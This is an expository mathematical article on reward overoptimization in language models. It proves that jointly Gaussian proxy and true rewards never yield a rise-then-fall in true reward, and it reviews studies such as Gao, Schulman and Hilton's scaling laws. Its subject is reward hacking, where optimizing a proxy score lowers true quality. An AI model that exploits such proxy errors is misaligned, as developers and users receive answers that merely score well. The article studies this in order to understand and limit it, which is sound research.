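# Why jointly Gaussian proxy and true rewards never produce overoptimization

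## Proxy rewards, selection and overoptimization

A proxy reward is a score that stands in for the true reward, which is what people care about but cannot easily measure. Selecting for a high proxy reward usually raises the true reward at first, but sometimes overoptimization follows, where stronger selection keeps raising the proxy while the true reward falls. This cannot happen in one of the simplest statistical models of an imperfect proxy. If the two rewards follow a bivariate Gaussian distribution with positive correlation, stronger selection on the proxy always raises the expected true reward. Experiments with language models often find that the true reward does fall, so at least one of the Gaussian model's assumptions must be false there.

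The general worry is older than machine learning and is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy. Its usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". This is a useful warning, but it leaves open how a measure fails and whether the failure means a smaller gain or an actual loss.

### A language model and a reward model

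Suppose a language model writes four answers to a user's question. A second model, the reward model, scores each answer, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The developers want the answer to be helpful or accurate, but people have to check carefully to find out whether it is. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes the usual solution, which is to train a model to predict human preferences and use its predictions as the proxy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also lists programmatic verifiers, such as tests that code must pass, and labels produced by other AI systems as possible sources of the proxy.

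Call the true reward of an answer V and its proxy reward U. The error is the difference between them, X = U − V, so that U = V + X. Some invented numbers for the four answers:

| Answer | True reward V | Error X | Proxy reward U |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.1 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| D | −0.9 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

The user receives answer C. Its true reward of 0.6 is above the four answers' average of 0.25, so selection has helped. But it is well below C's score of 1.6, and answer B had a higher true reward. C won partly because it is good and partly because the reward model overrated it.

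An error in the proxy reward can be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is still correct, so the answer with the highest score is the best one. The effect of an error depends on how it varies from one answer to another, especially among the answers with the highest scores.

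### Correlation and the Gaussian

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when they vary together. Write μ for a mean and σ for a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean). The correlation of V and U is then

ρ = E[(V − μ_V)(U − μ_U)] / (σ_V σ_U),

where E stands for the expected value, the average over all the answers that the language model might write. It runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that answers with above-average scores tend to have above-average true reward. This is a statement about the whole population of answers, and most of those answers are ordinary. A correlation says little about the rare answers at the very top of the scale, which are the ones that strong selection finds.

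The Gaussian, or normal, distribution is the familiar bell curve, with density

f(x) = exp(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²)) / (σ√(2π)).

The tails thin out very fast because the exponent contains a square. About 2.3% of draws lie more than two standard deviations above the mean, and about 3 in 100,000 lie more than four.

A bivariate Gaussian distribution describes two quantities at once. With each variable measured in standard deviations from its mean, as z_V and z_U, the joint density is

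f(v, u) = exp(−(z_V² − 2ρ z_V z_U + z_U²) / (2(1 − ρ²))) / (2π σ_V σ_U √(1 − ρ²)).

On a scatter plot, jointly Gaussian proxy and true rewards form a cloud with elliptical contours, tilted upward when their correlation ρ is positive. The tilt is the same near the middle of the cloud as at its edge, and the argument that follows relies mainly on this.

Joint Gaussianity is a stronger condition than each reward being Gaussian and the two being positively correlated. Let the true reward V be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the proxy reward U equal V when V lies between −3 and 3, and −V otherwise. By symmetry, U has the same distribution as V, and their correlation is about 0.94, which is high for a reward model. But every answer with a proxy reward above 3 has a true reward below −3. The pair is not jointly Gaussian, which cannot be detected from the two separate histograms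 or the correlation.

The regression curve, g(u), is the mean true reward among answers whose proxy reward equals u. In the example just given, the curve rises in a straight line until the proxy reward reaches 3, then drops from 3 to −3. When the proxy and true rewards are jointly Gaussian, the curve is a straight line throughout.

### Three rules of selection

Best-of-n, the rule used in the running case, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Selection gets stronger as n grows, and there is no selection when n = 1.

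Threshold selection keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a cut-off t. One could do this by drawing answers until one exceeds t. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses threshold selection as a second model of optimization and suggests that it could describe an agent that picks an acceptable action at random.

Exponential tilting keeps every answer but multiplies its original probability by exp(bU), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If one answer scores one point higher than another, a tilt of b = 1 multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 2.7. This rule exactly maximizes the expected proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Developers commonly use that objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a language model on a reward model's scores.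 Training only approximates the exact solution. Nobody can sample from it for a real language model because the rescaling requires a sum over every possible continuation of the text, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*.

The penalty in that objective is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which also serves as a common measure of selection strength. For an original distribution Q and an optimized distribution P it is

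KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)),

a sum over all answers y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as P puts more weight on answers that were rare under Q.

For threshold selection the KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the probability of clearing the bar, so keeping the top 1% costs log 100, or 4.6 nats. For best-of-n the formula is

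KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-n gives 0.19 nats with two samples, 1.8 with 16, and 5.9 with 1,000. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples, so best-of-n is an inefficient way to apply very strong selection.

The formula is exact when the proxy reward varies continuously, as in the Gaussian model, because ties never occur. For an actual language model it is an upper bound. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved this, correcting earlier work that had treated the formula as an equality. In the paper's counterexample, a model has only two possible answers, equally likely. Best-of-n can at most always choose the better one, which gives a KL divergence of at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The gap is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the most likely answer, so the formula is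 usually accurate for long answers, which tend to have very low individual probabilities. For example, if no answer has a probability above one in a billion, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.002 nats.

However, two methods with the same KL divergence can have different effects. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve a similar improvement. KL divergence is a good measure of selection strength within one method, but it can mislead when used to compare methods.

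All three rules use only the proxy reward, so they treat answers with the same score alike. The expected true reward after selection is therefore an average of the regression curve g(u), weighted towards high scores, and it can fall only if g slopes downward somewhere.

### Shortfall and overoptimization

Two different disappointments go under the name of Goodhart's law, and the rest of the subject depends on keeping them apart.

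A shortfall means that the true reward rises less than the proxy reward. Suppose an answer's proxy score is the sum of its true reward V and an error X, which are independent and have the same distribution with mean zero. On average, V and X then contribute equally to the score, so an answer that scores 2 has an expected true reward of 1, and an answer that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2. The shortfall doubles from 1 to 2, but the expected true reward doubles too. Although both scores overstate the expected true reward, the answer with the higher score is still the better choice.

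Economists call this the winner's curse. In an auction, the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Khalaf and colleagues use the same term for best-of-n, because a larger pool of answers is more likely to contain one that the reward model scores far too highly.

Overoptimization means that the expected true reward first rises and then falls as selection grows stronger. This fall is the downturn. Khalaf and colleagues call the point where it begins the hacking threshold, and a developer who knew that point would stop there. A mere shortfall has no such point, so the only reasons to stop are the compute that sampling uses and the risk of losing whatever else the original model did well.

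A shortfall is also meaningful only when U and V are on a common scale, while a fall in true reward can be identified without one. If a reward model doubled every score, best-of-n would choose the same answers and the true reward would not change, but the apparent shortfall would grow.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, reserve "overoptimization" for the regime in which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, which is close to the sense used here. Other writers also apply the word to optimization that has merely stopped helping. The meaning of "weak Goodhart" varies even more. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses it to mean that the correlation between proxy and goal vanishes among the top scorers, so that further optimization is useless, and uses "strong Goodhart" to mean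 that the goal declines. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic* uses "weak Goodhart" to mean only that the highest scorers are not the very best, though they may still be very good.

An imperfect proxy does not have to make the true reward rise and then fall. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible curves: steady improvement, improvement and then decline, decline and then improvement, and decline from the start. In their abstract, they call the rise and fall "inevitable" for a broad class of selection methods, which is hard to reconcile with their listing steady improvement as a possibility.

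### Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the best-known attempt to classify these failures, distinguishes four effects. The causal and adversarial effects require someone to intervene in the system or game the measure, while the other two can arise from selection alone.

Manheim and Garrabrant model the "regressional" effect with a proxy that equals the goal plus normally distributed noise, or U = V + X with X Gaussian in the notation used here. A regulator keeps only the states whose proxy value exceeds a threshold. A state can pass the threshold because of a high V, a high X or some of both, so the selected states have above-average noise, and their true value is predictably below their proxy value. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable because any inexact measure will show it, but they add that the selected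 states can still be expected to have a higher V than the rejected ones.

The "extremal" effect arises when selection pushes the proxy to values so unusual that its usual relationship with the true reward no longer holds. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this was true throughout its training data, and then keep rewarding length even when extra words no longer help.

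If V is also Gaussian and independent of X, the regressional model is a special case of the bivariate Gaussian, with correlation σ_V/σ_U. The correlation is about 0.71 when V and X have equal variance. The bivariate Gaussian is more general because it also allows the error X to rise or fall in proportion to the true reward V.

### The puzzle

The simplest model of an imperfect proxy predicts that stronger selection on the proxy keeps raising the true reward, though by less than it raises the proxy, because some of the selection favors noise. Gao and colleagues derived this prediction for a Gaussian true reward with independent Gaussian noise, but the curves they reported rose and then fell. Practitioners see the same pattern, and RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes training runs in which the reward keeps climbing while evaluations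 on other tasks peak and then decline.

Since the mathematics is not in doubt, the assumptions are the more likely problem. The equation U = V + X holds by definition, because X is the difference between U and V, but it is a substantial assumption that X is Gaussian or independent of V. One reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* objected to independence. The reader argued that experts ordinarily judge research proposals fairly, but that a proposal written with superhuman skill at manipulation would completely break the link between their judgment and the proposal's quality, and did not expect such a failure to resemble random noise. The objection is plausible, but it does not establish which departure from the Gaussian model occurs in the reward models tested so far, and several different departures would bend the curve downward.

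This section starts with proofs because they show exactly which assumptions keep the true reward rising. It then gives constructed numerical examples that break those assumptions one at a time, and ends with empirical studies of learned reward models.

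## Proof that true reward keeps rising in the bivariate Gaussian model

The true reward of each answer is the sum of its best straight-line prediction from the proxy reward and a residual, which is the error in that prediction. When the two rewards are jointly Gaussian, the residual is independent of the proxy reward, so selecting answers by their proxy reward leaves the average residual at zero, however strict the selection is. The average true reward of the selected answers therefore equals their average prediction. With a positive correlation, that prediction rises with the proxy reward, so any increase in the average proxy reward produces a proportional increase in the average true reward.

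### The residual argument in symbols

Let s be the slope of the prediction,

s = Cov(U, V) / Var(U) = ρσ_V / σ_U,

and define the residual R by

V = μ_V + s(U − μ_U) + R.

The residual has mean zero. It is also uncorrelated with U, because Cov(U, R) = Cov(U, V) − s Var(U) = 0. Both properties hold for any two variables with finite variances.

U and R are linear functions of U and V, so they are jointly Gaussian too. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are also independent, because the only term in their density that mixes the two variables contains their correlation ρ. When ρ is zero, this term vanishes and the density becomes a function of U multiplied by a function of R, so U and R are independent.

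Now take any rule that chooses answers by their proxy rewards alone, and write E_sel for the average over the answers it chooses. Since E_sel[R] = 0,

E_sel[V] − μ_V = s(E_sel[U] − μ_U).

The gain in true reward is s times the gain in proxy reward. Equivalently, a rule that raises the mean proxy reward by k of its standard deviations raises the mean true reward by ρk of its own. Finding k is therefore enough to give the true gain for best-of-n, threshold selection or exponential tilting.

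A residual uncorrelated with the score would not be enough to guarantee that true reward keeps rising. In the earlier example, where the proxy has the wrong sign beyond ±3, s is 0.94 and the residual is uncorrelated with the score by construction. But an answer that scores 3.1 has a residual of −3.1 − 0.94 × 3.1, or about −6.0, and strong selection picks answers with scores this high.

### The ellipse picture

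Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa present the result as a picture in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, with the proxy reward on the horizontal axis and the true reward on the vertical axis. The mean true reward at each proxy score follows a line through the leftmost and rightmost points of each elliptical contour. This line is shallower than the long axis of the ellipses. Along a vertical line at a given score, the density is highest where the line just touches an ellipse, and because the density along the line is Gaussian, its peak is also its mean.

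A footnote to the essay gives the residual argument in geometric form. Subtracting sU from every true reward shears the picture so that the axes of the ellipses are horizontal and vertical. Every vertical slice then has its center at the same height, and adding sU back puts these centers on a straight line. Thomas and Kwa conclude that the proxy is "inefficient, but it's not doomed", but they warn that Gaussian tails are too thin to be a safe default assumption.

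### Best-of-n

Let m_n be the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables. The highest of n proxy rewards is on average m_n standard deviations above the mean, so

true gain = ρσ_V · m_n.

Lee, Yang and colleagues prove this formula in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) for software agents that write several candidate programs and use a low-compute judge to decide which one to run. Their proof also covers a step that the general argument skips. Best-of-n compares n scores at once, so the formula requires that the losing scores carry no information about the winner's residual. This holds because the n answers are independent draws. Lee and colleagues also point out that the formula is the breeder's equation of quantitative genetics, in which the response to selection is the product of selection intensity (m_n), selection accuracy (ρ) and the spread of the trait (σ_V).

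The value of m_n comes from an integral,

m_n = n ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(z) is the probability of a value below z. For two draws it equals 1/√π, or 0.564. John D. Cook's *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) has a table of the expected distance between the largest and smallest of n draws, which by symmetry is twice m_n. For larger samples, the article *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which its authors recommend for n up to 100 million.

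Adding a draw can never lower the maximum, so m_n keeps increasing, but slowly. Lee and colleagues prove that m_n is at most √(2 ln n). For any a > 0, exp(a·m_n) is at most the expected value of exp(a × the maximum). That expected value is at most n·exp(a²/2), the sum of the expected values of exp(a × the draw) over the n draws. Taking logarithms gives m_n ≤ (ln n)/a + a/2, and setting a = √(2 ln n) gives the bound.

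Suppose the true reward has standard deviation 1 and the error is independent of it, with standard deviation 4/3. The proxy reward then has variance 1 + 16/9 = 25/9 and standard deviation 5/3. The correlation is 1/(5/3) = 0.6, and the slope s is 1/(25/9) = 0.36. The ellipse's long axis has a slope of 0.45.

| n | m_n | Proxy gain | True gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.6 |
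| 10 | 1.539 | 2.56 | 0.92 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.508 | 4.18 | 1.50 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.241 | 5.40 | 1.94 | 3.5 |

The gap is the average error of the winning answer. The gap and the true gain both keep growing because, at every level of selection, each extra point of proxy reward consists of 0.36 points of true reward and 0.64 points of error. In this model the proxy is exactly as informative at n = 1,000 as at n = 2, but a developer who saw only the widening gap might think it was becoming less informative.

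The returns diminish. The first tenfold increase in sampling adds 0.92 to the true reward, the second adds 0.58 and the third adds 0.44. A million answers would bring the total to only about 2.9. In a noisy experiment, this slowing growth could easily look like a plateau, but not like a sustained fall.

The true reward contributes to a very high score even when the error varies more, because Gaussian tails thin out so fast that one extreme value is much rarer than two moderately high ones. As Thomas and Kwa note, a normal variable that is at least four standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above. In the worked example, if an answer scores 5 points above the mean, the most likely split is 1.8 points of true reward and 3.2 points of error. The density there is about 13 times higher than at the split where the error supplies all 5 points.

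A correlation of 0.6 is easier to interpret as an accuracy. Lee and colleagues show that in the Gaussian model a judge with correlation ρ picks the better of two candidates with probability

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π,

which is about 70% at ρ = 0.6. The appendix of *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also starts from a Gaussian true reward with Gaussian noise, and relates a reward model's accuracy to the regret of a policy optimized against it. Another way to describe the quality of a proxy is the noise-to-signal ratio √(ρ⁻² − 1) in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), which here is 4/3, the ratio of the two standard deviations.

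More sampling is a poor substitute for a better proxy. Lee and colleagues compare a judge that is right on 61.5% of pairs (a correlation of 0.35) with one that is right on 79.4% (a correlation of 0.80). The weaker judge needs 907 candidates to match the stronger judge's result with 8. They present this as an idealization because real program scores are bounded, unlike Gaussian ones.

### Threshold selection

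Write τ = (t − μ_U)/σ_U for the cut-off t in standard deviations. The mean of a standard normal variable above τ is

λ(τ) = φ(τ) / (1 − Φ(τ)),

which statisticians call the inverse Mills ratio. The denominator is the probability of clearing the cut-off. The numerator is the integral of zφ(z) from τ upward, which equals φ(τ) because the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z). Therefore

true gain = ρσ_V · λ(τ).

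Raising the cut-off removes the lowest of the remaining scores, so λ always increases. In the worked example, the true gain is 1.05 when keeping the top 10% of answers, 1.60 for the top 1%, and 2.02 for the top 0.1%.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study threshold selection when the true reward and the error are jointly Gaussian but may be correlated. If c is their covariance, the slope becomes

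s = (σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c),

and for high cut-offs the mean true reward grows like s times the cut-off. Their lemma assumes that the true reward varies more than the error. This is sufficient but stronger than necessary, since the slope is positive whenever σ_V² + c is. In the worked example the error varies more than the true reward, and the true reward still rises without limit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that the correlation between proxy and true reward among the selected answers tends to zero as the cut-off rises. In the worked example it is 0.60 among all answers, 0.23 among the top 1% and 0.19 among the top 0.1%. The regression curve stays the same, but answers above a high cut-off have very similar scores while their residuals vary as much as before, so the scores explain less of the variation in true reward.

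Majka and El-Mhamdi call this combination "benign" Goodhart, because the correlation disappears while the true reward keeps growing. It is a counterexample to the argument in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that further optimization is useless once the correlation among the top scorers vanishes. Moving from the top 1% to the top 0.1% still adds 0.42 to the mean true reward. A weak correlation among high scorers is therefore poor evidence that the true reward will soon fall.

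### Exponential tilting

When the proxy reward is Gaussian, the factor exp(bU) adds bu to the exponent of its density, which becomes, up to a constant,

−(u − μ_U)² / (2σ_U²) + bu = −(u − μ_U − bσ_U²)² / (2σ_U²) + constant.

After reweighting, U is still Gaussian with the same variance, but its mean is higher by bσ_U². The weights depend only on U, so the residual keeps its distribution and stays independent of U. The mean true reward therefore rises by s·bσ_U², which equals b·Cov(U, V).

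Tilting does not change the covariance matrix. Its entries are Var(U), Cov(U, V) = s Var(U) and Var(V) = s² Var(U) + Var(R), and tilting leaves s, Var(U) and Var(R) unchanged. The distribution of answers therefore moves up the regression line without changing shape, and the relationship between proxy and true reward stays the same however far it moves.

The KL divergence follows from the ratio of the new density to the old one. Its logarithm is b(U − μ_U) − b²σ_U²/2. Under the tilted distribution the average of U − μ_U is bσ_U², so the average of the logarithm is

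KL = b²σ_U² − b²σ_U²/2 = b²σ_U²/2.

Hence bσ_U = √(2KL). Since tilting raises the mean proxy reward by bσ_U standard deviations,

true gain = ρσ_V · √(2KL).

In the worked example, a tilt of b = 1 raises the mean proxy reward by 2.78 and the mean true reward by 1.00, with a KL divergence of 1.39 nats from the original distribution. Best-of-10 has almost the same KL divergence, 1.40 nats, and raises the mean true reward by 0.92.

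No method can do better than tilting for a given divergence. Aouad and colleagues give a short proof that if a reward is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no policy within a KL divergence of K from the original can raise its mean by more than σ√(2K). Their proof uses the fact that, for any function f of the answer, the mean of f under the new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the mean of exp(f) under the original policy. If f is a positive number a times the reward minus its original mean, the gain is at most K/a + aσ²/2. This bound is smallest at a = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

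A developer who could measure the true reward directly and tilt on it would gain σ_V√(2K), the most the bound allows. Tilting on the proxy gives ρ times that gain. An imperfect proxy therefore loses a fraction 1 − ρ of the possible gain, 40% in the worked example, however hard one optimizes. Best-of-n gains slightly less, between 91% and 94% of what tilting would at the same divergence for n between 2 and 1,000.

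In the Gaussian model, a plot of true reward against the square root of the KL divergence is a straight line for tilting and nearly straight for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues use the same horizontal axis, d = √KL, and fit their best-of-n curves with d(α − βd). The β term bends the curve downward, but the Gaussian model has no equivalent of a β large enough to produce a peak.

Correlation by itself guarantees far less. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) contains a lower bound on the true gain that does not assume normality. In standard deviations of the true reward, the gain is at least

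(1/ρ) · (proxy gain/σ_U − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the optimized distribution has moved. The square root allows for the worst case, in which selection favors the errors as strongly as the movement permits. For the tilt of b = 1 in the worked example, χ² is about 15 and the bound is −2.4. Knowing only that the correlation is 0.6, one could not rule out a large loss, whereas joint Gaussianity guarantees a gain of 1.00.

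### The lemma of Gao, Schulman and Hilton

Gao and colleagues prove a version of the result in an appendix to their study of overoptimization. They assume that the true reward V is Gaussian and that the error X is independent of it. They then consider two cases: the error is also Gaussian, or it always stays within some distance δ of its mean. For any fixed score u, the lemma states that

E[V | U = u] = μ_V + (u − μ_V − μ_X) · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²) + ε.

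In the Gaussian case, ε is exactly zero, and the formula is the regression line with the slope s for independent errors. Gao and colleagues describe optimization as split between the true reward and the noise in proportion to their variances. In the worked example, the true reward has variance 1 and the noise has variance 16/9, so their shares are 36% and 64%.

In the bounded case, the error distribution can have any shape, and ε becomes negligible compared with σ_X² as δ shrinks to zero. The proof sets both means to zero. An answer with score u and error x has true reward u − x, so the mean error at that score is an average of x weighted by the densities f_V(u − x)f_X(x). Since f_V is almost a straight line over a very narrow range of errors, replacing it with its tangent at u gives a mean error of about −σ_X² f_V′(u)/f_V(u), which equals uσ_X²/σ_V² when V is Gaussian. When u is above the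 mean, slightly lower true rewards are more common than slightly higher ones, so a high score more often comes from an overrated answer than from an underrated one.

The bounded case has a limitation. It describes what happens at one fixed score as the error shrinks, so it does not by itself exclude a dip at some much higher score for an error of a given size. A direct calculation fills this gap. With V Gaussian and X independent of it, differentiating the regression curve gives

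g′(u) = 1 − Var(X | U = u)/σ_V².

An error that stays within δ of its mean has a variance of at most δ² at every score. The curve therefore rises everywhere if δ is smaller than σ_V, the standard deviation of the true reward, so errors within this bound are harmless at any strength of selection.

Because their measured curves do not keep rising, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise violates the lemma's assumptions or some other effect is at work. They mainly suspect the reward model's failures on unfamiliar answers. More recently, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report in *From Curiosity to Caution* that accuracy on school mathematics problems rises and then falls as n grows. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that the lemma's conclusion does extend to other light-tailed error distributions.

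### Zero and negative correlation

If ρ = 0, all three formulas give a gain of zero. Jointly Gaussian rewards with zero correlation are independent, so selection leaves the entire distribution of true reward unchanged. The developer pays for extra samples without making the answers better or worse.

If ρ is negative, the true reward falls from the first step. With ρ = −0.2 and σ_V = 1, best-of-2 lowers the mean true reward by 0.11, best-of-10 by 0.31 and best-of-1,000 by 0.65. This harm does not count as overoptimization here because the true reward never rises first, and the best choice is not to select at all. The correlation is negative only if σ_V² + c is negative, which means that the error falls by more than one point, on average, for every point the true reward rises.

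The sign of ρ thus determines the direction of the whole curve. A bivariate Gaussian can produce two of the four shapes that Khalaf and colleagues list, steady improvement and decline from the start, but not the two that change direction.

Differences between prompts do not change this result. A reward model might have a correlation of 0.7 on cooking questions and −0.1 on legal ones, with jointly Gaussian rewards within each prompt. Under best-of-n, the average gain over all prompts is m_n times the average of ρσ_V. If that average is positive, the overall curve keeps rising as n grows, even though the legal answers keep getting worse. The same holds for tilting with a single value of b, where the average gain is b times the average covariance. The average over prompts can therefore fall after rising only if the rewards are not jointly Gaussian within at least some prompts.

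### Averages and single answers

The theorem concerns expected true reward, so a single selected answer can still be bad. In the worked example, the residual has a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8. An answer that scores 5 points, or three standard deviations, above the mean has an expected true reward 1.8 above average. It is worse than the average answer only if the normally distributed residual falls more than 1.8/0.8 = 2.25 standard deviations below its mean, which has a probability of 1.2%.

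For best-of-n, we must also average over the winning score. The chance that the winner has below-average true reward is 50% without selection, about 14% for best-of-10, 4% for best-of-100 and 0.9% for best-of-1,000. This chance keeps falling because the residual is independent of the score, not just zero on average. Increasing n shifts the winning score upward without changing the residual's spread, so the winner becomes less likely to fall below any given level of true reward.

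Even so, stronger selection often makes an individual answer worse. Suppose a developer chooses the highest-scoring of ten answers, then draws ninety more and chooses again from all 100. The average true reward rises by 0.58, but on about 27% of prompts the new winner has a lower true reward than the old one. The new winner has a higher score, but its residual may be so much lower that its true reward falls.

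Gao and colleagues give an example of this from their experiments, using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten samples, the reward model chose the correct answer, a sponge. With a hundred, it chose an answer about a tornado, which had a higher proxy reward but scored much lower on the gold reward model, the larger model that stood in for the true reward. A reversal like this on one question is compatible with jointly Gaussian rewards, but a rise and then a fall in the average over many questions is not, unless sampling noise can explain the fall.

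## Proofs beyond the Gaussian case: which errors are harmless

In the Gaussian proof, the regression curve g(u), which gives the mean true reward at proxy score u, is a straight line. The proof needs this only to get an exact formula for the gain. A downturn is impossible as long as g never slopes downward. Many non-Gaussian pairs of rewards meet this weaker condition, including some with very heavy tails. If the error is independent of the true reward, whether the condition holds depends mainly on the shape of the error's distribution.

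### A rising regression curve rules out a downturn

Stronger selection multiplies the weight of each score u by a factor w(u) that never decreases as u rises. When the number of samples rises from n₁ to n₂, w(u) is proportional to F(u)^(n₂ − n₁), where F(u) is the share of answers that score below u. When a cut-off rises, w(u) is zero for scores that no longer pass and a constant for scores that still do. When the tilt increases from b₁ to b₂, w(u) is proportional to exp((b₂ − b₁)u).

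The factor averages one under the weaker selection, so the change in mean true reward is a covariance:

E_strong[V] − E_weak[V] = Cov_weak(w(U), g(U)).

To find the sign of the covariance, draw two independent scores U and U′ under the weaker selection. Twice the covariance equals the average of (w(U) − w(U′))(g(U) − g(U′)). If w and g never decrease, the two brackets never have opposite signs, so the covariance cannot be negative. Khalaf and colleagues rely on the same property of best-of-n, which statisticians call a monotone likelihood ratio.

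If g does fall somewhere, the result depends on the selection rule. For threshold selection, let T(t) be the mean true reward above the cut-off t, and let f be the density of the proxy reward. Then

T′(t) = (T(t) − g(t)) · f(t) / (1 − F(t)).

Raising the cut-off slightly above t discards the answers that score t. This improves threshold selection exactly when those answers are worse on average than the ones that remain, that is, when g(t) is below T(t).

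For exponential tilting, the mean true reward is E[V exp(bU)] / E[exp(bU)]. Its derivative with respect to b is Cov_b(U, V), the covariance of the proxy and true rewards under the tilted distribution. Increasing b therefore raises the mean true reward only while this covariance is positive. For best-of-n, with n treated as continuous, the derivative with respect to n is the covariance of V with log F(U) among the selected answers.

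Khalaf and colleagues turn such conditions into an algorithm, HedgeTune, which looks for the selection strength at which the derivative is zero. It needs a sample of answers with known true rewards, or with a stronger judge's scores in their place.

### The first correction to the Gaussian formula

Expanding the tilted mean in powers of b shows how a non-Gaussian pair first departs from the straight line:

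E_b[V] − E[V] = b · Cov(U, V) + (b²/2) · E[(U − E[U])²(V − E[V])] + …

The second term is negative if answers with unusually high or low scores tend to have a below-average true reward. For jointly Gaussian rewards, the second term is b²·s·E[(U − E[U])³]/2, where s is the slope of the regression line. This is zero because a Gaussian is symmetric. All later terms are also zero because the exact gain is linear in b.

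Suppose the proxy reward is standard normal, the true reward has standard deviation 1, and

g(u) = 0.6u − 0.1(u² − 1).

The correlation is 0.6, as in the earlier worked example, but the regression curve now bends slightly and starts to fall at u = 3. Only about one answer in 740 scores that high. The third moment in the expansion is −0.2, and the later terms vanish, so the gain from tilting is exactly 0.6b − 0.1b². The gain peaks at 0.9 when b = 3 and returns to zero when b = 6. For a Gaussian pair with the same correlation, the gain at b = 3 would be 1.8.

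With threshold selection on the same pair, the gain peaks at 0.99, at a cut-off of about 2.7. The regression curve is still rising there, but some answers above the cut-off score well beyond 3, and they pull the average down to the level of the answers at the cut-off.

The correction can be negative even if the true reward never falls. This happens when g is a straight line and the proxy scores have a longer tail on the low side. Tilting then has diminishing returns. The third moment can be estimated from unselected answers, but it describes only weak selection.

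### Dips that do not lower the best-of-n average

Best-of-n mixes winners from a wide range of scores, so its average can keep rising even though g dips. Write q = F(u) for the proxy quantile, which runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and suppose

g = q − 1.58q² + 0.8q³.

This curve falls from 0.205 to 0.198 between the 53rd and 79th percentiles. The mean of q^k for the winner is n/(n + k), which gives a best-of-n average of 0.173 for one sample, 0.197 for two, 0.205 for five and 0.208 for ten. The average approaches 0.22 without ever falling.

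A deeper dip changes this. The curve g = q − 1.681q² + 0.825q³ falls from 0.185 at the 44th percentile to 0.140 at the 92nd. The best-of-n average rises from 0.146 to 0.156 at n = 2, falls to 0.142 at n = 20, and then rises towards 0.144 as n grows.

This second curve is a counterexample to the main theorem of Khalaf and colleagues, which states that the average true reward has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. Their proof applies a result about the sign changes of a fixed function to a function that changes with n. The conclusion holds if g has a single peak, because best-of-n weighting cannot make the average cross a horizontal level more often than g does. If g does not have a single peak, a developer who stops at the first downturn might miss a later recovery, and HedgeTune might return the wrong turning point.

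### Three families with a rising curve

Let A and B be jointly Gaussian standard normal variables with correlation ρ > 0. Let the proxy reward be a strictly increasing function of A, and let the true reward be V = k(B) for a nondecreasing function k. Given A = a, B equals ρa plus a residual independent of A. Raising a therefore raises B for every value of the residual, and k(B) cannot fall. So the expected true reward never decreases as the proxy reward rises, whatever the marginal distributions of the two rewards.

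Best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks the answers, so stretching or squeezing the proxy's scale doesn't change which answer wins. Transforming the true reward changes the size of the gain but not its direction. For example, suppose an answer is correct exactly when B is positive, and the correlation of A and B is 0.6. Half of all answers are then correct, but the winner is correct about 85% of the time for best-of-10, 96% for best-of-100 and 99% for best-of-1,000. Both rewards can therefore be far from Gaussian without any overoptimization.

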